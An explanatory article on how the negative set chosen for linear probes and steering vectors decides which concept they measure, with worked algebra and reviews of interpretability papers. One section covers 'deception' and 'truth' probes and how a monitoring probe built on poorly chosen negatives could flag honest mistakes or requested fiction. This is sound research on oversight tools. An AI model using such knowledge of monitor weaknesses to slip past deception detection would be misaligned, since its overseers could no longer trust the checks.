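# How the choice of negative examples decides which concept a probe measures

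## What a probe is and why it needs negative examples

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal numbers of a neural network to find out whether the network represents some property of its input. Probes are used in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. To build one, a researcher collects inputs that have the property (the positive set) and inputs to compare them with (the negative set), runs both through the network, and looks for a direction in the internal numbers that separates the two sets. Researchers name the probe after the positive set and usually give that set most of their attention, but the direction depends just as much on the negative set.

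Suppose the concept is "cat" and the positive set is a few hundred sentences about cats. If the researcher compares them with sentences about dogs, both sets involve animals, pets, fur and trips to the vet, so the difference is whatever the network represents about cats but not dogs, perhaps purring or litter trays. If the comparison is with sentences about other animals, such as horses, herring and wasps, being a pet and living indoors also become differences, since most of those animals do neither. If it is with sentences about random nouns such as "treaty" or "gravel", being about an animal also becomes a difference, and probably a large one.

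A researcher who uses dogs as negative examples is measuring how cats differ from dogs, while one who uses random nouns is measuring how cats differ from things in general. Both may well call the result a "cat probe", but the two probes can disagree badly about a new sentence, such as one about a dog. The random-noun probe will tend to score it high, because a dog is much more like a cat than a treaty is, while the probe trained with dogs as negatives will score it very low.

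### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In the model that *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examines, the list has 2,304 entries. These can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with 2,304 axes, where averages, distances and angles work as they do in two dimensions. A sentence yields one point per token at each layer, so the researcher has to pick a layer and a token. Many pick the last token because the model can use the whole sentence when computing its activation.

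A direction is an arrow in this space along which some property is supposed to vary. The best-known example comes from older word models, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if one arrow stood for gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) review the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions, and argue that any such claim is well defined only relative to a particular model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. They point out that two studies of "gender" can be about different things, since one tested whether masculine nouns turn into feminine ones and another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. The negative set is part of the dataset, so on their account it is part of the claim too.

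A linear probe scores an activation by projecting it onto the direction, which measures how far the activation lies along that direction. A threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* sets the threshold halfway between the average scores of the positive and negative sets.

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they point opposite ways. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles, so even a cosine of 0.3 can be far higher than expected by chance.

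Researchers usually measure how well a probe works by its AUROC (many papers write AUC), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the value does not depend on the choice of threshold. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of diagnostic statistics, defines the same measure with a random diseased person and a random healthy one. The result can depend heavily on the comparison group. For example, a blood test might separate pneumonia patients from healthy volunteers almost perfectly but do poorly at separating them from bronchitis patients. A probe needs negative examples for both training and testing. If both sets come from the same source, a high AUROC is weak evidence about how the probe will score examples from other sources.

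### Two ways to obtain a direction

The simpler method is the difference of means. The researcher averages the activations of the positive set, averages those of the negative set, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a vector that points from the center of the negative set to the center of the positive set.

A probe needs negative examples because the average activation of cat sentences also reflects many properties unrelated to cats: that the text is English, that it is prose, and that the token ends a sentence. Subtracting the average activation of the negative examples cancels what the two sets share and keeps every average difference between them, including those the researcher didn't intend. These unintended differences are called confounds. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists some common ones (length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format, and the framing of the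 task) and treats constructing the contrast as a central problem in its own right.

One defence is to use minimal pairs, in which the two inputs differ, as nearly as possible, in only one property. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", with the changed word last.

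Logistic regression, the other standard method, gives each axis a weight, then adjusts the weights until the positive examples receive a high probability of being positive and the negative ones a low probability. The weights form the direction. Because the method uses the individual examples and not just two averages, it can find a better separation when the clouds have awkward shapes, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains. But with thousands of axes and only a few hundred examples, many different directions can separate the training sets perfectly. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025), which works with images and calls such directions concept activation vectors, notes that the optimiser may then determine which one results.

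Studies often run both methods on the same data. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), for example, uses both to separate rhetorical questions from informational ones. The resulting directions can differ, but both methods use only two sets of activations and a label for each set, so neither has access to the concept "rhetorical" itself.

### Reading and steering

Researchers can use a direction to read a property, by projecting new activations onto it to get scores, or to steer the model, by adding the direction to its activations while it runs to change the output. Subtracting the direction should push the output the other way. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) do both with the same directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and call them "emotion probes" when they read from them.

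*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes what makes a direction good for reading from what makes one good for steering. A direction is good for reading if it separates positive activations from negative ones. A direction is good for steering if an activation has to move along it before the model treats the property as having the opposite value. The two directions may differ, since a network can carry information that it does not use for the behaviour in question.

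A poorly chosen negative set can cause problems in both reading and steering. When someone uses a probe to detect a concept, it can produce false positives. In steering, it is more likely to cause side effects. For example, someone who adds the direction for "cat against random nouns" to get more cats may get more animals of every kind.

### Four kinds of contrast

Most negative sets fall into one of four kinds.

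| Contrast | Negative set | Example | What can separate the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling | Another member of the same category | Cat against dog | Traits that cats have and dogs lack |
| Opposite | The other pole of a scale | Happy against sad | Position on the scale from sad to happy |
| Neutral | Examples in which the attribute is absent | Happy against emotionless text | Happiness, and also emotion as such |
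| General | Random examples, or the average of a broad collection | Cat against random nouns | Anything typical of cats, including being an animal |

"Happy" appears twice in the table, and the two versions are easy to confuse. A probe trained on happy against emotionless text may give a furious letter of complaint a fairly high score, because the letter is full of emotion. Training a probe on happy against sad text gives no such reason for a high score, because both sets are emotional and the emotion cancels out. This second probe will also give a score to a list of spare parts, but its training didn't determine what that score should be.

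For some concepts, it is not obvious which end of the scale should be treated as the concept. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) treat sentiment and political leaning as concepts with two poles. They pool examples from both poles to capture the whole scale rather than just "positive" or "negative".

Researchers often use the general contrast for convenience. "Cat" has an obvious counterpart, but it is hard to find one for backtracking, which means dropping one line of reasoning and trying another. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) take the average activation of text in which a model backtracks and subtract the average over their full dataset. They describe this as a common fallback when matched counterparts are unavailable.

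A study can combine these kinds of contrast. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write stories for 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This is a general contrast in form, because the baseline is the mean of a broad collection. But every story has a character feeling something, so the subtraction largely removes what the emotions share, as a contrast between sibling concepts would. The researchers used emotionally neutral transcripts only afterwards, to clean the directions. They found the main ways activations vary across those transcripts and removed those components.

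### Where the term "contrast class" comes from

The negative set is a list of examples, and the contrast class is the range of alternatives those examples represent. The same list can represent more than one contrast class. Three hundred sentences about dogs might represent dogs, pets other than cats, or, less plausibly, everything that is not a cat.

The term "contrast class" comes from the philosophy of explanation. In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) argued that a question of the form "why P?" is incomplete. Its full form is "why P in contrast to the other members of X?", where X, the contrast class, is a set of alternatives. In his example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve untouched. "Because he was hungry" answers the second question but not the first. Van Fraassen credited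 the observation to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson that circulated in 1974.

Another of his examples is closer to what happens in a probe. A mother asks why her eldest son has paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis. If she is comparing him with her other sons, the answer is that he had syphilis and nobody treated it. But that doesn't explain why he has paresis and the other members of his country club don't, if they all had untreated syphilis too. In the same way, being an animal distinguishes cats from gravel but not from dogs.

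Philosophers disagree about how much this adds. According to *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, it is now commonly accepted that most or all explanations involve contrasts. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (online 2022) replies that the contrastive and ordinary readings of a why-question, properly understood, are equivalent. Anyone who builds probes could make a similar reply by putting the alternative in the name, as in a "cat rather than dog" probe. That would be a good habit, but it wouldn't settle whether different comparisons lead to the same direction in the network, which is a question about the network rather than the wording.

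### Concept, or concept relative to an alternative

A probe may measure a concept on its own or only relative to an alternative. Van Fraassen remarks that nobody is "older", or a neighbour, except in relation to someone else. If directions work like that, "the cat direction" is incomplete until we say what cats are being contrasted with. Alternatively, the network may have a single direction for "cat", which some negative sets recover more accurately than others.

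High accuracy does not distinguish between these. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that a probe can classify well by relying on something merely correlated with its concept. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a 2019 post on probes for grammar, raised a related doubt about whether a successful probe has found something in the network or has just learned the task from its labels.

The choice of negative examples matters more when the label is "deception" or "truth" and someone means to act on the score. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains its "deception" probes on a pair of instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, with true facts as the model's response. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses truthful, deceptive and neutral instructions, and the deceptive one tells the model to answer incorrectly. "Deceptive" could therefore mean different from truthful or different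 from neutral. In both studies it describes behaviour under an instruction, which differs from a model misleading its user unprompted. The "truth" probes in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) compare activations for the same prompt with a positive answer, such as "Yes", and a negative answer added at the end. The truth score is the difference between the two activations along the probe's direction.

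A monitoring system might use a probe to flag deceptive answers. If the probe's negative examples were all honest answers that were also correct, it may have learned to detect falsehood, and it could flag an honest mistake as deception. If they were all plain factual statements, it might give the same label to fiction that the user asked for.

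## The algebra of changing the negative set

A small example shows how the negative set affects the arithmetic. Suppose a network represents nouns by four features: how strongly each noun involves being an animal, a pet, a feline and a canine. Each activation is then a list of four numbers instead of a few thousand. The numbers below are illustrative, and "cat" means a domestic cat.

| Average activation | Animal | Pet | Feline | Canine |
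|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lynx | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Teapot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other animals | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random nouns | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The random nouns sit slightly above zero on "animal" and "pet" because a few of them will be words like "horse" or "hamster".

### One concept, three probes

Subtracting each of the dog, other-animals and random-noun rows from the cat row gives three directions, and a researcher could label any of them "cat". To score a noun, we multiply its four numbers by the matching entries of the direction and add the results. With random nouns as negatives, for example, a cat scores 2.7 × 3 + 1.9 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 12.9. The threshold is halfway between the scores of the two training averages.

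| Negative set | Direction | Cat | Negative average | Threshold | Dog | Lynx | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other animals | (0, 1.5, 1, 0) | 4 | 0.75 | 2.375 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Random nouns | (2.7, 1.9, 1, 0) | 12.9 | 1 | 6.95 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 0 |

The random-noun probe classifies both the dog and the lynx as cats. A cat scores 11.9 points more than the average random noun, and 7.29 of those points come from the animal feature, 3.61 from the pet feature and only 1 from the feline feature, so this probe mostly measures whether something is an animal. The other-animals probe mostly measures whether something is a pet, because the pet feature supplies 2.25 of the 3.25 points separating a cat from the average other animal. The dog therefore scores above its threshold and the lynx below. The dog probe gives no weight to the animal or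 pet feature, so a lynx gets the same score as a cat, and a teapot, which is neither feline nor canine, scores at the threshold.

The cosine similarity is about 0.20 between the dog and random-noun directions, 0.39 between dog and other-animals, and 0.62 between other-animals and random-noun. Each probe still separates its own two training averages, so testing it on more examples of the same two kinds would not reveal the problem.

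Raising the random-noun probe's threshold to 12.4 would put the dog on the correct side, but only because the example has no noise. Suppose that nouns of each kind scatter around their average, independently in each feature, with a variance of 1. The random-noun probe then separates cats from dogs with an AUROC of only 0.58, while the dog probe reaches 0.84. These figures come from a textbook formula that converts the gap between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations, into an AUROC for bell-shaped distributions. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses the same formula.

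### The shift is the same for every concept

Write P for the average activation of the positive set, and A and B for the averages of two negative sets. Replacing A with B changes the vector by

(P − B) − (P − A) = A − B.

P cancels, so the change depends only on the two negative sets. In the example, switching from other animals to random nouns adds (2.7, 0.4, 0, 0), which is nearly all in the "animal" coordinate. The same switch would add the same vector to a probe for lynxes or teapots.

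This has an awkward consequence for anyone who compares concepts with each other. With random nouns as negatives, the cat and lynx directions have a cosine of 0.82. With other animals as negatives, the cosine is 0.12. Nothing about cats or lynxes has changed, but the random-noun baseline puts a large "animal" component into both vectors. The effect is just as visible in real models: Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found average cosines of 0.68 to 0.84 between vectors for different mathematical concepts that shared a single baseline, and about 0 after subtracting the average over all the concepts instead. (Vectors centred in that way add up to zero, so an average cosine near 0 is what the arithmetic leads us to expect.)

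If two concept vectors have the same baseline, subtracting one from the other cancels the baseline and leaves a direct contrast between the two concepts.

Skipping the subtraction amounts to using a negative average of zero, which is a problem in language models because their activations usually aren't centred on zero. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, separately over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and looked up which words each average most strongly promoted. The top five were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". Subtracting the average activation over a sample of general training text changed the fantasy list to words like "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports list to words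 like "victorious" and "cheering".

They attribute this to a large constant part of each activation that has nothing to do with the genre, which the average activation on general text approximates. They wanted a method for concepts with no obvious opposite, such as fantasy, but centring also helped with other tasks. On six simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital, steering the language model GPT-J with the centred vectors produced 45.7% correct answers at one layer, against 29.2% without centring. Centring did not help at every layer.

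A general contrast still depends on which general examples the researcher picks. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) obtains a direction for a word by subtracting the average activation over 100 baseline words. By the identity above, a different list would shift every concept's direction by the same vector. A list with many animals, for example, would slightly reduce the "animal" component of every direction.

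### Mixed negatives give a weighted average

Adding some dogs to the random nouns looks like an easy repair. If a share q of the negative set comes from A and the rest from B, its average is qA + (1 − q)B, and the resulting vector is

q(P − A) + (1 − q)(P − B).

So the mixed contrast is the weighted average of the separate contrasts. With equal numbers of dogs and random nouns, the cat direction becomes (1.35, 0.95, 1, −0.5). It now has a negative weight on "canine", as we hoped. But a dog still scores 5.45, above the threshold of about 4.96, so the probe classifies dogs as cats even though half its negative examples were dogs.

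This happens because the vector from random nouns to cats is about 3.45 long and the vector from dogs to cats is only 1.41, so random nouns influence the direction more than an equal share of dogs does. The mixed direction has a cosine of 0.94 with the random-noun direction and 0.53 with the dog direction. Dogs would have to make up more than 59% of the negative set before this probe rejected the average dog.

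Hard negatives, which closely resemble the positives, therefore influence a difference of means less than one might expect. A researcher who wants each contrast to have equal influence could scale them all to the same length before averaging, but scaling changes the comparison, so it is not a neutral correction.

*AutoLexSteer* gives a real example of averaging contrasts. It steers a model towards a word such as "bank" and away from related words, using lists of clues that point to one word or the other. For "bank" the related words are "treasury", "lender", "brokerage", "exchange" and "fund", so there are five vectors with the same target. Their pairwise cosines are only around 0.3 to 0.4. The clues for "bank" also vary from pair to pair, so changing the negative word may not explain all of the difference between the vectors.

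If five such vectors were equally long, with cosines of 0.35 between them, their average would have a cosine of about 0.69 with each one. In *AutoLexSteer*, averaging raised the steering score (on a scale from 0 to 2) from 1.28 to 1.46 on prompts that already suggested the target. The average also worked to some extent for related words not used to build it, scoring 0.59, compared with 0.23 on unrelated prompts.

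### Subtracting the overall average

Researchers often subtract the average of the whole dataset, including the positive examples. This looks like a mistake, since some of the positives end up on both sides, but it does no harm to the direction. If the positives make up a share p of the data, and R is the average of the rest, then the overall average is pP + (1 − p)R, and

P − [pP + (1 − p)R] = (1 − p)(P − R).

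Subtracting the overall average from a concept's average gives the contrast between the concept and the rest of the data, multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the concept's share of the data. The contrast class is therefore everything else in the dataset. In the emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues, the vector for "happy" is 170/171 times the contrast between "happy" and the average of the other 170 emotions.

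The identity is exact only if both averages count tokens in the same way. In their backtracking study, Venhoff and colleagues compute the positive average over only the stretches of text that show the behaviour, so the identity is not quite exact there. They then rescale every vector to the length of the average activation, which removes a factor like 1 − p anyway.

The shortening does matter to anyone who skips the rescaling. If positives make up 20% of the data, the steering vector is 20% shorter, so the same multiplier has a weaker effect. The threshold also shifts. If the positives average 1 and the rest average 0, the threshold should be 0.5, but the midpoint between the positive average and the overall average is 0.6. Some positives would then fall below the threshold even though the direction is the same.

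### Classifiers also use the spread

The three identities hold exactly for differences of means. Other methods look at how the examples scatter as well as where their averages lie. The easiest to follow is linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction with the largest gap between the two average scores relative to the spread of scores within each set. The answer is

w = Σ⁻¹(P − N),

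where N is the average of the negative set and Σ, the within-class covariance, is a table of how much each feature varies inside the sets and how the features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which examples vary a lot anyway, and corrects for features that carry the same information.

Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the averages of the positive and negative examples differ by (1, 0.8). The difference of means uses both features, while discriminant analysis gives (1, 0) and ignores the second. Because of the correlation, an increase of 1 in the first feature normally goes with an increase of 0.8 in the second, which matches the difference in averages. Once we know the first feature, the second adds no information about the label.

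The two directions have a cosine of 0.78 but nearly the same AUROC, 0.75 and 0.76 for bell-shaped data, so quite different directions can score similarly well. The scores can also differ a lot. If the averages differ by (1, 0) and the correlation is still 0.8, discriminant analysis gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), and the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88. The second feature has the same average in both sets, but it gets a large negative weight because subtracting it cancels some of the noise in the first.

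It would be a mistake here to interpret a classifier's weights as a description of the concept. Brain imaging researchers met this problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) warns that a classifier can give substantial weight to measurement channels unrelated to the signal of interest, so the weights need to be transformed before they are interpreted.

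According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, discriminant analysis and the difference of means give the same direction if both sets have the same spread, equal in all directions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) relates the angle between the two directions to how uneven the spread is. By a standard inequality, if the largest variance in any direction is κ times the smallest, the cosine of that angle is at least 2√κ/(κ + 1). This bound is 0.6 for κ = 9, as in the two-feature example, but only 0.02 for κ = 10,000, so the two directions can be nearly perpendicular. Researchers often add a small constant to every variance to keep the inverse stable, and a larger constant brings the discriminant direction closer to the difference of means.

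Changing the negative set affects discriminant analysis through both the average and the spread. Take the half-and-half mixture of dogs and random nouns again, with the same unit scatter around each kind of noun. The large gap between dogs and random nouns now counts as variation within the negative set, so the method reduces the weight on "animal" and "pet". The direction becomes roughly (0.68, 0.48, 1, −0.75). A dog scores 2.24 against a threshold of 2.62, so this probe rejects it, although the difference-of-means probe accepted it on the same data. A lynx scores 3.04 and still passes, because the negatives included no wild cats. Discriminant analysis can make better use of a varied negative set, but it can't learn a distinction that is absent from that set.

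Logistic regression has no such formula, and neither does the support vector machine, a related method that finds the widest gap between the sets. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, proves that with unlimited data and equal covariances, logistic regression arrives at the discriminant direction. If the sets are perfectly separable, logistic regression moves towards the direction with the widest gap instead. Ying and colleagues found that replacing logistic directions with discriminant directions had little effect on their comparisons, but that the difference of means gave different results.

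The methods' thresholds can differ too. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) notes that, for bell-shaped classes with equal covariances, discriminant analysis uses the midpoint as its threshold if both classes are equally common. That condition will rarely hold in a search for cats, because few collections are half cats.

### The same data can give nearly unrelated directions

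Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, ran all three methods on one dataset. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, such as one to answer in JSON (a data format) and another to answer in plain prose. The positive set was the cases where the model followed the developer, and the negative set was the cases where it followed the user. At its best layer, the difference of means predicted the outcome with 81% accuracy, logistic regression with 92%, and the mean difference multiplied by the inverse covariance with 97%.

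The 81% barely exceeds the 80% reached by a classifier that knew only which instructions were in conflict and how they were phrased. The directions were also very different. The mean absolute cosine across layers was 0.022 between the difference of means and its inverse-covariance version, 0.069 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the two classifiers. Random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional space would average about 0.012.

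So a low cosine between two probes does not show that they had different contrast classes or that they will score examples differently. The ordinary cosine counts every direction equally, including those in which activations barely vary, where a disagreement between the probes hardly affects any score. Ying and colleagues recommend weighting the cosine by the covariance of the test data. In the two-feature example above, this raises the similarity between (1, 0.8) and (1, 0) from 0.78 to 0.97, which fits their nearly equal AUROCs.

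Across 24 datasets and several models, the weighted cosine between a probe and one trained on the test task explained at least 93% of the variation in the first probe's AUROC in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. Isolating the effect of a new negative set means keeping the method fixed and comparing scores as well as angles.

### Separating examples and moving them

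The best directions for reading and for steering can differ for a geometric reason. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* describes it with pairs of inputs that differ in one property, such as a true statement and its false counterpart. The translating direction, t, points from the false statement's activation to the true one's. The separating direction, n, is perpendicular to the boundary between all the true statements and all the false ones.

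Suppose truth lies along t = (1, 0), and statements also vary in familiarity, along f = (0, 1). Familiarity then moves a statement parallel to the boundary, and the separating direction n is the same as t. Now suppose f = (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with truth. High familiarity now moves a false statement towards the true side. For familiarity not to affect the separation, n must be at right angles to f, which gives n = (0.8, −0.6). The cosine between n and t is then 0.8, although every pair still differs only by a step along t.

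Steering along n would also reduce familiarity, because adding (0.8, −0.6) adds 1.25 units of truth and removes 0.75 units of familiarity. The difference of means gives t if true and false statements are equally familiar on average, because familiarity cancels. If true statements are more familiar on average, familiarity is a confound, and the difference of means includes some of it.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make the same distinction with "cat" and "happy". A feature has a representation vector, which the network adds to an activation when the feature is present, and a probe vector, which reads the feature out. The probe for "cat" has to be at right angles to the representation of "happy", but the two representations don't have to be at right angles to each other. They prove that a feature's representation and probe vectors can still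 work when they are almost at right angles to each other. On this account, neither of the cat vectors is more properly called "the" direction for cats.

This suggests using classifiers for reading and differences of means for steering. *The Geometry of Truth* supports the advice on steering. It tested pushing false statements towards "true" and true ones towards "false", on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated the statement like a genuine one of the other kind. With directions from statements about cities, logistic regression scored 0.13 and 0.19 respectively in a 13-billion-parameter model, while the difference of means scored 0.77 and 0.90. In a 70-billion-parameter model the gap mostly disappeared, and logistic regression did better at pushing true statements towards "false".

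EleutherAI's *diff in means* gives a theoretical argument that the difference of means is the best choice for editing a two-valued concept in the worst case, when we don't know how the network uses the concept. It also cites a proof that removing this direction is necessary and sufficient to stop any linear classifier from telling the two classes apart. But the two classes are only the positive and negative sets used to compute the direction. Removing the cat-minus-dog direction from the four-feature network would leave cats and random nouns differing by (2.7, 1.9, 0.5, 0.5), so a classifier could separate them easily.

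The evidence from Balp-Straffon and colleagues is less clear. Their inverse-covariance direction separated the examples best but steered poorly, raising the rate at which the model followed the developer only from 0.132 to 0.156. The direction that steered best, reaching 0.530, was an average of four logistic regression directions, one for each kind of conflict. They did not report steering with the plain difference of means. These results show that good separation doesn't guarantee good steering, but they are weak evidence about which method steers best. There is also no neat way yet to obtain both directions from the same pairs. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* attempts this, but its equations force n and t to be equal.

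### What the algebra leaves open

The cat probes disagree so much because the example has no feature unique to cats. If we add a fifth feature with a value of 10 for cats and 0 for everything else, the three directions have pairwise cosines of 0.95 to 0.98, and all three probes reject the dog, the lynx and the teapot. The identities still hold, and switching the negatives from other animals to random nouns still adds 2.7 to "animal" and 0.4 to "pet", but that shift is now small compared with the component all three directions share.

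Algebra shows how the direction changes with the negative set. Whether the change is large enough to matter depends on which features the model has, how strongly it represents them, and how it arranges categories and their members. We need measurements on real activations to determine this and to find out which of these networks a real model resembles.

The algebra also doesn't determine which contrast is right. Someone sorting photographs at a shelter that takes in only cats and dogs can use the dog probe, because its score for a teapot doesn't matter there. Someone searching all of a company's documents for mentions of cats needs negatives that include dogs, wild cats and teapots, and a method that keeps the easy negatives from outweighing the hard ones.

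## Whether a concept has a direction of its own

Researchers disagree about which version of the cat example real networks resemble more, the one with a feature unique to cats or the one without. Some think a concept such as "is an animal" has its own vector in the model, which any sensible comparison recovers more or less accurately (the feature view). Others think only differences between alternatives have a definite direction, so "animal" has none until someone specifies the alternative (the contrast view).

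The contrast view predates large language models. *Machine Learning, Clustering, and Polymorphy* (2013) describes categories as arising from contrasts with other existing categories. *Modelling Semantic Categories using Conceptual Neighborhood* (2019) similarly represents a category as a region in a vector space, and taking neighbouring categories into account can make the most natural region much larger.

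*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) makes the fullest case for the feature view.

### Features and contrasts at the output

Park and colleagues distinguish a binary contrast, such as dog against cat, from a binary feature, such as whether something is an animal. Dog against cat is a sibling contrast. The animal feature is closer to a general contrast, with everything that isn't an animal on the negative side.

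Their theory covers only the last step of a language model's computation. The model stores a list of numbers, called an unembedding vector, for every token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it takes the inner product of the final activation with each of these vectors (multiplying matching entries and adding the results). The results are scores called logits, which the model converts into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter.

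By their definition, a vector represents "animal" if adding it to the final activation makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. It must not change the relative odds of two animal words. If it made "dog" more likely relative to "cat", it would partly represent "dog".

Adding a vector v changes the logit difference between "dog" and "cat" by the inner product of v with the difference between their unembedding vectors. That change has to be zero, so the two unembedding vectors must have the same inner product with v. Call this inner product the word's score. The same argument applies to any two animals, and to any two words that aren't animals, such as "teapot" and "treaty". All animals therefore share one score, and all other words share another. If we set the score of the other words to zero, every animal has the same positive score b.

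If such a vector exists, an animal scores b higher than a non-animal, whether the non-animal is a treaty or a fern. In this precise sense, a concept could have a direction of its own. But a given method may not find that direction, since a difference of means would still include any confounds.

Park and colleagues also prove that, if the vectors exist, the vector for a member of a category consists of the category's whole vector plus a part at right angles to it. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" therefore both contain the vector for "animal", and subtracting one from the other cancels it. A sibling contrast thus contains no part of the category's vector, but this holds only for categories that include both alternatives. Subtracting "eagle" from "dog" cancels "animal" but not "mammal", because an eagle is not a mammal.

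The right angles appear only after a transformation called whitening. Park and colleagues subtract the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary, then rescale the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction. This is meant to put concepts that can vary independently, such as a person's sex and the language of the text, at right angles. When they subtracted the average but skipped the rescaling, the predicted right angles between a category and its members did not appear.

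Subtracting the same vector from every token's vector shifts all the logits equally, so it doesn't change what the model does. The model's output therefore fixes only the differences between tokens, and the researcher chooses the point from which to measure "the" vector for cats. Park and colleagues choose the vocabulary average because it puts words outside a category close to zero. Their feature vectors thus come from a contrast with the whole vocabulary, which makes the two views closer than they first appear. The feature view still needs something to compare "animal" with, but it adds the claim that comparing with any non-animal gives the same answer.

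### The WordNet tests

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, with "mammal" under "animal". They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. The noun tests gave largely similar results on LLaMA-3-8B.

The researchers estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, using a variant of discriminant analysis, and scored the remaining 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for everything else. The held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the average for the held-out words fell to about 0. This is the best evidence here for the feature view, because words left out of the estimate could score well only by sharing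 something with the other members.

They also tested adding a vector to the final activation. A vector pointing from "plant" to "animal" raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. It changed the gap between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.22, so it did favour some animals over others. The vectors in this test also came from the full word lists, so the result doesn't show how well they work on new words.

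To test hierarchy, the researchers subtracted a parent category's vector from its child's vector and measured the cosine between the result and the parent's vector. The theory predicts 0, and the measured values were close to 0. In one control, they replaced the real parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from 0. In another, they shuffled the unembedding vectors, and the cosine stayed near 0 even though the vectors no longer matched the words' meanings.

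The inner product between the parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference stayed near 0 because the child's words are also in the parent's list. Suppose the parent category contains three tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The parent's average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a child category containing only the first token has the average (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the parent's average from the child's gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the inner product of this difference with the parent's average is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, whatever the tokens mean.

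To reduce this effect, Park and colleagues drew 70% of each category's words independently. The real vectors stayed near 0 and the shuffled ones dropped to around −0.2, so meaning does have some effect. But each of the child's words still had a 70% chance of being in the parent's sample. If the words were unrelated, with vectors at right angles, and half of the parent's words were in the child category, this partial overlap alone would give about −0.24. A stricter test would use parent and child word lists that share no words.

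### Random words look the same

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a 2024 post, and its longer follow-up, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran Park and colleagues' code on other lists of words. One list had five meaningless categories of about 100 words each, the first of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories showed the same right angles in similar plots as animals had in Park and colleagues' work.

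The random categories also formed a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent shape in more dimensions. Park and colleagues had predicted that natural categories would form simplices. In the follow-up, the same patterns appeared with random, untrained unembedding vectors.

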